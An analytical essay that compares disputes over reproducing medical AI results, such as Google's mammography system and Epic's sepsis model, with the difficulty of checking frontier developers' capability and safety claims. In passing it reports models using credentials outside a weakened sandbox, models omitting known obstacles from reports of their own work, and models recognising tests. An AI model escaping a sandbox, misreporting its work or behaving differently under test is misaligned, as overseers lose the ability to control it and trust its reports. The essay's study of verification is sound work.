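# What medical AI reproducibility disputes imply for verifying frontier AI capability claims

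## The medical disputes and the kinds of checking they demanded

A result in medical artificial intelligence is reproducible if people outside the development team can confirm it. Reproducibility became an open dispute around 2020. By then, several companies and university groups had published papers in leading journals reporting that software read medical images about as well as specialists did. Some of those papers came without the code, trained model or patient data needed to check them. Medicine has since tried to address the problem with public code, tests at new hospitals, supervised access to records, advance registration of studies and randomised trials.

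A similar problem now exists for general-purpose AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the best current performance, publish results on what their models can do and how dangerous they are, but keep much of the material behind those results private. Whether the medical remedies would also work for these models depends on what each remedy checks. The medical disputes are a good place to find that out, because the two sides argued in print about one specific claim and researchers have since tested the system again.

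### Terms

A modern AI model learns from examples. Training software adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, and a developer may test one checkpoint and release another. Engineers choose hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the size of each adjustment and the length of training.

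A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare systems. A general-purpose model's score also depends on the harness, the software that controls the model's prompts, tools, memory, retries and time limits during a test. Frontier developers report these scores in a system card, a document that gives a model's test results and safety findings.

Medical papers measure performance using sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Most systems produce a score for each case, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that the system gives a randomly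 chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

"Checking" can mean reproduction, external validation or an audit. Reproduction means obtaining a study's result again from its own code, data or described methods. External validation means testing a finished system on data or tasks its developer did not choose, as hospital researchers did with a sepsis-warning model sold by Epic, a health-records software company. In an audit, an outsider with access to private material (raw results, code, records of how the work went) examines whether the developer's account of it is true. An external validator needs a way to run the system but not its training code, while an auditor may never run the system at all. Developers therefore have to hand over very different material depending on the type of check, which a general demand for "transparency"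 tends to obscure.

### The exchange in *Nature*

The clearest of the medical disputes concerns a Google system that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women without symptoms for breast cancer. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Godbole and colleagues (2020) claimed that the system outperformed radiologists in specific settings. They also claimed that it made screening faster and more robust, and generalised to populations beyond those in its training data. The paper appeared in January and made headlines at the BBC, CBC and CNBC, according to UHN (2020), the Toronto hospital network whose researchers led the response.

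McKinney and colleagues did not publish their training code. They wrote that it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They argued that the written description in their supplement was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with publicly available software libraries.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, checked the description to see whether that was so. The Google system consisted of three networks, called the lesion, breast and case models. The critics looked for six training settings for each network. Of the eighteen entries in their table, eight read "missing" and one "unclear". The description omitted the size of the lesion model's training adjustments and the length of its training. For the case model, it omitted even the optimiser, the algorithm that makes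 the adjustments. McKinney and colleagues had also left out their settings for data augmentation, the random alterations made to training images to give a model more variety to learn from. These can change performance considerably.

The critics also objected, more generally, that small details of code can markedly affect both training and the evaluation of results, so even a long and careful written description is a poor substitute for the code itself.

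The critics wanted the code first. They did not accept Google's internal tools as an excuse, because the company could still have released the code with documentation and added small artificial examples or a small public dataset to show how the system handled new images. They also wanted the fitted model, meaning the architecture and the weights. They were more flexible about data. Privacy rules protect patient records, McKinney and colleagues had properly disclosed that they held their two datasets under licence, and only about 20 per cent of biomedical papers had open raw data, up from under 1 per cent in the early 2000s. Where images had to stay private, the critics asked for the system's predictions and the true labels. At a minimum, they wanted some highly trained, independent investigators to have a way to access the data and verify the analyses.

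The request for predictions and labels was modest, but granting it would have allowed a fair amount of checking. With a table of each woman's score from the system and whether she turned out to have cancer, a statistician can recompute the published sensitivities and specificities, try other thresholds and check the error bars without seeing the images or Google's code. An investigator would need deeper access to find out whether some of the test images had also been used for training, or whether the scores really came from the system in the paper.

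Haibe-Kains and colleagues pointed to genomics, where researchers have shared complex software and sensitive data for decades under guidelines that journals and funders enforce. They thought the standard should be even higher in medicine where lives are at stake, since a result that nobody can check may lead to unwarranted and even harmful clinical trials. They concluded that the failure to share had turned a scientific publication into the "promotion of a closed technology". Benjamin Haibe-Kains, the first author, told UHN that the study was beautiful on paper but that "if we can't learn from it then it has little to no scientific value". He also blamed journals for relaxing their own guidelines for papers about AI.

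That last judgement is probably too strong, because a hospital can benefit from a working system that nobody there could rebuild. But readers of the 2020 paper could not check for themselves whether its system worked.

### What Google answered

*Nature* printed a reply from seven Google employees directly after the critique by Haibe-Kains and colleagues. They agreed with the principle and conceded that the original article had omitted hyperparameters. They thanked the critics for spotting the omission and supplied the hyperparameters, along with more detail on augmentation, in an addendum. The dispute therefore produced a correction and settled the narrow question of whether the peer-reviewed description was complete, which it was not.

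Google's researchers replied that the larger of their two data sources, OPTIMAM, is a British mammography database that any researcher can apply to use. Google had helped to pay for it, and another group had already published results from it. The other images came from an American hospital system, whose review board had weighed the benefits against the privacy risk and approved sharing them with one trusted party. Google did not own those images and could not pass them on. Small public collections of mammograms exist, but the researchers said that using only these would give an extremely limited picture of how an algorithm might do in a clinic. These points are sound, but an outsider with access to OPTIMAM could only train or test a rival system, and would also need Google's model to check its numbers.

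The answer on code was weaker. The authors wrote that most of the work built on components Google had already made public, including two standard image-recognition networks and a toolkit for detecting objects in pictures. Much of the rest moved data in and out and coordinated training across the company's computing clusters, and they considered it of little scientific value. That may well be right for someone who wants to build a similar system, but someone who wants to check the result would start with this code, because a team can make mistakes in loading and sorting data that inflate a score, such as putting images of the same woman into both the training set and the test set.

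Google's authors argued hardest for withholding the model itself. Regulators commonly class such software as a medical device, and releasing one without oversight could lead to misuse. The law had not settled who was liable when medical AI goes wrong, so unrestricted access might expose patients, clinicians and developers to risk. Development also has to pay for itself, and they suggested a comparison with drugs and hardware devices. Finally, an attacker may be able to work out properties of the training data from the model's weights, which is serious when the data are patients' scans. The critics had foreseen this last point and had mentioned differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much a finished model can reveal about any one person. Google's authors cited work on the same technique as a sign that the problem was still under study.

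These are all reasons not to put the model on the open internet. They are much weaker reasons not to let a few investigators run it under contract on a machine that Google controls, an option the authors did not discuss. They also did not address the request for predictions and labels. This is odd, because releasing a table of scores and outcomes would have raised few of the problems they listed, at least for cases that researchers could already apply to see.

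The commercial argument had some basis. Google licensed the system to iCAD, a breast-imaging company, in late 2022, and the next year the two companies made a 20-year worldwide agreement to commercialise it, according to the newsletter article *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*. Several of the critics advised or held shares in other medical-technology firms.

### How a number arose, and whether it holds elsewhere

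Both sides argued mostly about what Google should release, which obscured a difference that matters for every remedy, between checking how a result was produced and checking whether it holds elsewhere. Code, settings and data let an outsider trace and repeat the steps behind a result and find errors in them. Only a new test can show whether the result holds in another clinic, with other machines and other patients. A team could reproduce the 2020 result exactly and still learn nothing about the next hospital, because that kind of reproduction reuses the old test cases. A hospital that runs the finished system on its own new cases can learn how well it works there without knowing how Google built it.

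Reproduction from a written description awkwardly mixes the two. In *Reproduction study using public data*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) rebuilt a 2016 system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They got AUCs of 0.951 and 0.853 on the two test sets, where the original team had reported 0.99 on both. They could not tell whether the gap came from their different data, their tuning, an error in the original work or a mistake of their own. The original code would have helped them rule out some of these explanations, and if they had also had the original weights, they could have tested the system without rebuilding it.

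A fresh test yields a score but doesn't explain it. If a system does badly at a new site, the people there will want to know how its makers trained it and on whose data, and the code and training records become valuable again. The critics were right to want them, but they were wrong, or at least went further than their argument supported, when they wrote as if the missing code were what prevented a proper clinical test of the Google system.

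### Later tests of the Google system

Google and its partners eventually ran fresh tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's decisions on past mammograms with those that human readers had made at the time. The mammograms came from five screening services of the NHS, the British public health service. The analysis covered 115,973 women, with 39 months of follow-up to see who developed cancer. The team replaced any woman whose images had already been used to train or test the system.

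In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and a panel arbitrates when local rules require it. The system was more sensitive than the first human reader (0.541 compared with 0.437). It was slightly less specific (0.943 compared with 0.952), but within the five-point margin the team had set beforehand. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the first reader's 7.54, and would have recalled 6.5 per cent of women for further examination, compared with the first reader's 5.5 per cent.

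The system's sensitivity was close to one half, which looks poor for a system that supposedly rivals specialists, because Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months, including those found between screenings or only at the next round three years later. When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had caught, sensitivity rose to 0.913. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees one without its counting rule will draw the wrong conclusion, and a rival developer could pick whichever rule makes its own product look best.

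The second part of the study was a live trial on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites, in which the system influenced no decisions. The team had set its threshold using historical images, mostly from 2016, while the live cases dated from the winter of 2023–24. The system ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both periods, but at that threshold it would have recalled too many women. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3 per cent at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first human readers. After the team adjusted the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for the human readers at both services. The team had aimed to keep the system within two percentage points of the human rate, and at the second service it was still well above that limit.

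Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to a combination of newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become less likely to recall women, and a changed mix of cases. The machine alone can make a large difference. In the historical data, the system recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on an older one. Neither reading the 2020 code nor perfectly reproducing the 2020 result would have revealed any of this.

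The live test also did not require Google to give its model away. Software at the screening services replaced the women's identities with codes and passed the images to the system in Google's cloud. In 2020 the two sides had argued over a downloadable copy as the way to let others apply the model to new images. Remote use is enough for external validation, as long as the people running the test can trust that the same system is running throughout.

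*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied a workflow in which the system replaces the second reader and people still arbitrate. Xi and Golden (2026) summarise the results for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. Twenty-two accredited readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. The combined workflow was no worse than the usual one, within the study's margin, and would need an estimated 46 per cent fewer human reads. But the arbitration panels also overruled the system on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged, most of them hard to spot. The benefit to a clinic therefore depends on how people treat the system's advice as well as on its accuracy. Randomised trials, such as the Swedish trial of another company's system, are needed to establish whether women end up better off.

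The new studies are stronger evidence than the original paper for the general claim made in 2020, that software of this kind can match specialists at reading mammograms. They do not confirm the original paper's figures. Kelly and colleagues tested version 1.2, an update with a changed architecture, and only on British women, so their study adds nothing on the American results. Google employees co-wrote both studies and helped design them, which makes this external validation in a rather weak sense. Other researchers can apply for the images that Kelly and colleagues used, a process that takes between two and twelve weeks. Anyone who gets them will have the mammograms but no copy of the model to run on them, which is roughly the position of an outsider with OPTIMAM access in 2020.

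## What frontier developers withhold, and how far the medical parallel holds

With frontier models, an outsider usually has the opposite problem, with access to the system but not the test. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, but developers write many of their own tests, run them on their own machines and publish the scores. How much an outsider is missing depends on what goes into a score.

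### The parts of a capability claim

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the conditions of the comparison.

OpenAI compared Astra at an effort setting called "xhigh" with Fable at its maximum. Effort settings control how much computation a model uses for reasoning before it answers, so some of the difference in cost may come from the different settings. More effort does not guarantee a better score. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 corrects the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort".

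The scores also cover different sets of tasks. Astra's covers all 122, but Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had triggered a fallback model. Anthropic's filters block Fable from answering high-risk cybersecurity and most biology research requests, and another Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two averages don't show whether the nine missing tasks were easy or hard, but Astra's score on the same 113 tasks would allow a like-for-like comparison.

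Anyone checking a score also has to know which checkpoint produced it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. When looking for dangerous abilities, this is a safer mistake than testing a weaker version, which would have made the result useless for that purpose.

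The harness can also differ from the product. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, in its coding program and in computer-use settings. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), these tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. A customer who repeated the tests would therefore be testing a different system.

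The choice of scoring rule matters as much here as the choice of which cancers to count did for the mammogram system. OpenAI's 5.5-point lead is on a measure that gives partial credit. On the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that OpenAI also reported, a piece of work must meet every requirement, and one invented citation reduces its score to zero. A model that does most of every assignment well would score high under the first rule and low under the second.

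The number of attempts can change a result just as much. A model that solves a task 20 per cent of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, chance of passing if it needs only one success in ten independent tries. If it must succeed on all five of five tries, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. OpenAI required five correct answers out of five on one benchmark of spreadsheet and report analysis, and Astra met that standard on 62.5 per cent of the questions. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it always fails the rest, to about 91 per cent, if every question is equally hard for it.

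Claims about AI performance on professional work also need a human comparison that reports who the people were, how long they had and what tools they used. Medical papers at least have a natural comparison, the doctor who now does the job.

### What one system card supplies

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 shows how much detail a developer may give and still leave the main conclusion uncheckable. The two names refer to one underlying model, and Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic had to decide whether this model had reached CB-2, its threshold for abilities relating to the synthesis of novel chemical or biological weapons. (CB-1 covers weapons that already exist.)

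thezvi quotes the results of an exercise in which teams wrote reports with the model's help. There were 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 in one about rare earths. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Most participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other, stated that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Anthropic also reported that the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

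The card identifies the system and gives the number of participants, a time limit, part of the scoring scale and a human comparison. The comparison is rather weak because it relies on the graders' estimates and the participants' impressions. A more serious omission is the figure that would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and calls such decisions "a function of vibes". Without that number, an auditor with every raw score could confirm the figures in the card but couldn't confirm the conclusion drawn from them.

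Training is the other large gap in disclosure. thezvi found no meaningful difference between this card's summary of training and those in earlier cards. According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters (roughly, weights), the architecture, or the training data and methods for Claude Mythos 5, the June 2026 predecessor. Without the training data, outsiders cannot rule out contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on test items or their answers.

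Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training items of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It then corrected this, because the training had also included the public test items. It also replaced a figure showing scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but readers could not have found the error from the scores.

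System cards do contain unflattering results. In one set of agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes an admission in OpenAI's November card that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The cards can also be detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly thirty pages on how well people can monitor the model. A reader may learn a great deal from the cards but still be unable to check any particular figure.

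### Once, at a rate, or never

How much of this material a checker needs depends on what the developer is claiming. Some claims are that a system did something once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means rewriting it in a form that a computer can check. For claims like these, the product is most of the evidence, because a checker can test it without re-running the model. To confirm that the model needed only 30 hours, or to find out how much people helped it and how many earlier attempts failed, a checker also needs the records of the work.

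A single success is also weak evidence of how often the system would succeed again. A claim about a rate needs a defined set of tasks, a fixed system, a scoring rule and a count of all attempts, including failures. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. With so many vulnerabilities, the sampling error on the first figure is only about 1.4 points either way, so luck in choosing them is unlikely to explain the gap. Contamination is a more obvious concern because the vulnerabilities were already public, and a checker would want to know whether the training data included descriptions of them.

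Claims that a system cannot or will not do something are the hardest to support. Testers who see no failures in n independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 1,800 clean trials, the system could still fail as often as about once in 600 uses. Even that limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added to the card's change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

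"Cannot" and "will not" claims also need different evidence. To show that a model cannot do something, testers have to try hard to get it to succeed, which researchers call elicitation. Without that effort, almost any model will look harmless. To show that a model will not do something, testers need reason to think that it behaves the same way outside the test.

Anthropic's tests of whether its models break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, show how a measured rate can be used to support a broader claim about safety. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox 3.1 per cent of the time, a large improvement on 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5's rate of 3.3 per cent is too close to Mythos 5.2's to distinguish the two. Most of the scenarios could be solved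 only by escaping, so the 3.1 per cent rate doesn't estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary work. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing also on monitoring, external tests and studies of the model's internals. Re-running the scenarios would therefore check only part of the evidence for that rating.

A threshold can make things worse if the measurement is vague. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. METR later estimated that AI research inside Anthropic, with a newer internal model, was going about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to 3 times. thezvi argues that Anthropic could not then be confident that Mythos 5.2 fell below its threshold for automated research. He is right at least about the confidence, because METR's estimate of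 1.9 is only just below 2 and its range extends to 3.

### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential safety claims about frontier models are often the least reproducible. They call this an "evidential inversion" because in most of machine learning, researchers have to show more of their work when they claim more. They want NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, to require an inventory of safety claims and a level of disclosure for each.

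They distinguish a descriptive claim, that a model achieved some score, from a normative one, that it is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. They focus on normative claims, including the use of a score to justify releasing a model, and set out five types, with an invented example of each. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks a system to find its faults, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, and a reward model is a second model that grades outputs during training.

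| Claim | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Safety training cut toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, reward model, test software, original checkpoint | Reward model and test software |
| An outside red team found no weapons uplift above the threshold | Protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
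| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, rubric, checkpoint | Jailbreaks and rubric |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

Vishwarupe and colleagues then rank claims by consequence. The least consequential are conventional image-recognition results, which usually come with code, weights and a fixed test set. Benchmarks of general knowledge are moderately well documented, since their prompts are often released. Safety tests are usually reported as a summary figure, red-team exercises are described in prose without a protocol, and conclusions about risk to society come with no method that a reader could trace.

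Their main case is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which they chose because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure now observable. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and another British research centre evaluated the model independently. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and much of the capability testing relied on Anthropic's internal methods.

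The ranking is persuasive, but it is a judgement. The authors did not sample claims and count how many an outsider could reproduce. The ranking also partly reflects what the claims are about. A conclusion that a model poses low risk combines many measurements with opinions about what attackers would do, so even full access to the code would not let someone reproduce it as they could an image-recognition score. Repeating a bad test also gives the same bad answer, and the authors reply to a similar objection by saying that reproducibility makes uncertainty traceable without removing it. That seems a fair and rather modest defence.

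*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), apparently the latest edition of a yearly scorecard on developers' disclosure, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and that companies were most opaque about their training data and computation. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives a mean of 41 for the 13 companies, four points above 2023. Vishwarupe and colleagues report a nine-point fall in a weighted average for leading developers, half the fall in the plain average.

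Part of the fall may come from changes to the Index itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the 2025 edition changed its indicators. The project made several of them stricter and scored some companies for the first time. New companies entering the average can't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, though the stricter indicators may explain some of it. The Index also measures how much companies disclose, not whether anyone can check their claims. The most telling evidence on whether claims can be checked is Vishwarupe and colleagues' finding, drawn from the Index, that no major developer adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests.

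### Reasons for secrecy

Google's researchers defended their secrecy in 2020 by citing patient privacy, medical device regulation, liability and the need to recover costs. Frontier developers mainly cite misuse, trade secrets and the theft of model weights. The developers' case is stronger than Google's in some ways.

A stolen mammogram reader would be of little use to a criminal. But a set of prompts that tests for help with biological weapons, together with the correct answers, could help someone build such a weapon, and attackers could follow a list of jailbreaks that worked. The weights are even more sensitive. Fable and Mythos share a model and differ in their safeguards, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without Fable's filters, and nobody could recall the copy.

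Developers have a stronger case for keeping trade secrets than critics usually allow. A rival that learned how a company had trained its model could use that knowledge immediately. Even publishing outputs is risky, because another developer can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic names illicit distillation as a concern, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against it for GPT-6.2. This risk is a reason not to release full test transcripts, even though they are among the most useful evidence for checking a developer's claims.

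Frontier developers can also face a constraint similar to patient privacy. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as another of the company's models, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those tasks presumably contain OpenAI's own code, so the company could not post them online, just as a hospital could not post its scans.

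These reasons justify withholding material from the public, but not necessarily from an approved investigator. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details are legitimately confidential and conclude that independent experts should examine them in private. They note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Developers that give outsiders such access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence what an assessment covers and whether it is published.

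The risk of theft is the strongest reason to withhold anything from trusted outsiders, and it justifies refusing them a copy of the weights, since each additional copy has to be guarded. They can still use the model on the developer's own machines. Confidentiality agreements can deal with most trade secrets, although Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the companies under review. The risk of misuse justifies limiting access to a small group of reviewers. Vishwarupe and colleagues also allow that some live tests for weapons uplift may be too sensitive even for confidential review, in which case the developer should not base a safety claim on them. That seems right, but the exception should be rare, given that governments routinely let cleared experts see dangerous material.

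The risk of misuse can also stop being a reason to withhold test details. In November 2026, OpenAI restricted its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted teams because of that risk, and two weeks later it put models with comparable capabilities on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. A developer that withholds test details to protect a restricted model should reconsider that decision when it sells a similar model to everyone.

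Publishing the tests might still help people evade them. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, replies in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) that cryptographers publish the algorithms that protect federal systems and that people trust the standards for that reason. He takes the analogy a little too far, because cryptographers still keep the key secret. A test's method and scoring rule can be public, like an algorithm, but its items lose their value if a developer trains on them.

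None of these reasons justifies withholding the effort setting, the number of attempts, the tasks left out of an average, the margin of error or, in most cases, the threshold for a decision. Publishing these details would give attackers almost no help and competitors little. Google conceded the equivalent point in 2020 when it supplied the missing hyperparameters.

### Where the parallel breaks

The mammogram system is built for one task and its errors have an agreed meaning, whereas a frontier model has no single intended use. OpenAI's launch claims for GPT-6.2 alone covered law, finance, coding and everyday tasks, and a good result in one field is weak evidence of performance in another. A hospital can check whether a medical system works on its own patients, but someone checking a general-purpose model first has to decide which tasks and users to check it for.

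A frontier model may recognise that it is being tested, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition in their November models. The model could then behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. An image classifier can't do this, so researchers validating one for clinical use can usually assume that being tested doesn't change its behaviour.

In some fields, though, frontier claims are easier to check than medical ones. Kelly and colleagues had to wait years to find out which women had cancer, but Taylor notes that anyone can download an unreleased OpenAI model's machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes, without access to the model.

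Frontier AI systems are often on sale, which for an outsider is the most useful difference from the medical case. In 2020 nobody outside Google and its partners could try the mammogram reader on a new image. Today any user can give Fable 5.2 a new task, although Mythos 5.2 is mostly for organisations that apply and are approved. Ordinary users get the filtered version, in which another model answers some of the questions.

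## Re-running the released system

Paying customers can test a developer's claims about a released model by running it on their own cases, much as hospitals test medical software.

### Testing Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors recognise it early. Epic's sepsis model gives each hospital patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it by 2021. Epic's internal documentation listed the model's AUC as between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare.

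Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Testers first need new cases, and the Michigan team used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Testers then have to decide what counts as a correct answer. The team combined public-health surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes and signs of organ failure, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

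Next, the testers run the system as its users would and keep only the output that could have helped someone. The Michigan team dropped alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Finally, the testers calculate the developer's own measure on the new cases. In Michigan, the AUC was 0.63, plus or minus 0.01. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, and about one alarm in eight was correct.

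The gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis rather than an arithmetical mistake, as Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

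Michigan researchers later found a more serious form of the same problem. The model did no better than a coin toss when they used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). A doctor who orders a test for infection already suspects one, so the order gives the model part of the answer. This is similar to contamination in a language model, where the score also rises for a reason that won't help with new cases.

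A single hospital's result isn't conclusive either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

New tests can also support a developer's claims. Epic released a second version in 2022, and its staff told researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting that the new version had reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and got AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The old version scored the same patients in the background and did worse at every site, so easier patients can't explain the new version's advantage.

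Even in this study, the developer had some influence on the numbers. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, which removed 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients. The score at which the model caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or get many false alarms.

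### Testing a model that is on sale

Frontier models suit this kind of test well, in some ways better than hospital software does. The Michigan team needed ten months of patients at a hospital that had installed Epic's product. Testers of a released model can send it tasks through its API, the interface that lets other software use it, and give a rival model the same tasks on the same day. A claim that a model solves a certain share of a benchmark comes with tasks and a scoring rule, so the tester knows what to calculate.

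Developers and outsiders tend to get similar scores on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, match those from independent runs.

The released version of OpenAI's o3 scored lower in outside testing than OpenAI had announced. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 had scored over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics on which every other model then scored below 2 per cent. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released model and published a score of about 10 per cent on 18 April 2025.

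Both figures may well be right. Chen had said that his came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation on each problem. It probably also came from a version with more computing power than the one customers received. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. The two tests also used different editions of the problem set, so Epoch's problems may have been harder on average. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned about 300 problems for the core of the benchmark, and with that many problems a score of 10 per cent is accurate to about 3.4 points either way.

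Epoch could not work out how much each difference contributed without running the December version. But four months after the December announcement, it could tell customers that the model they were getting solved far fewer of these problems than the announcement had led them to expect.

Being free to test a model also helps less if few people test it independently and promptly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of METR's evaluation reports. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the models' developers. Only three were produced without the developers, and those three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

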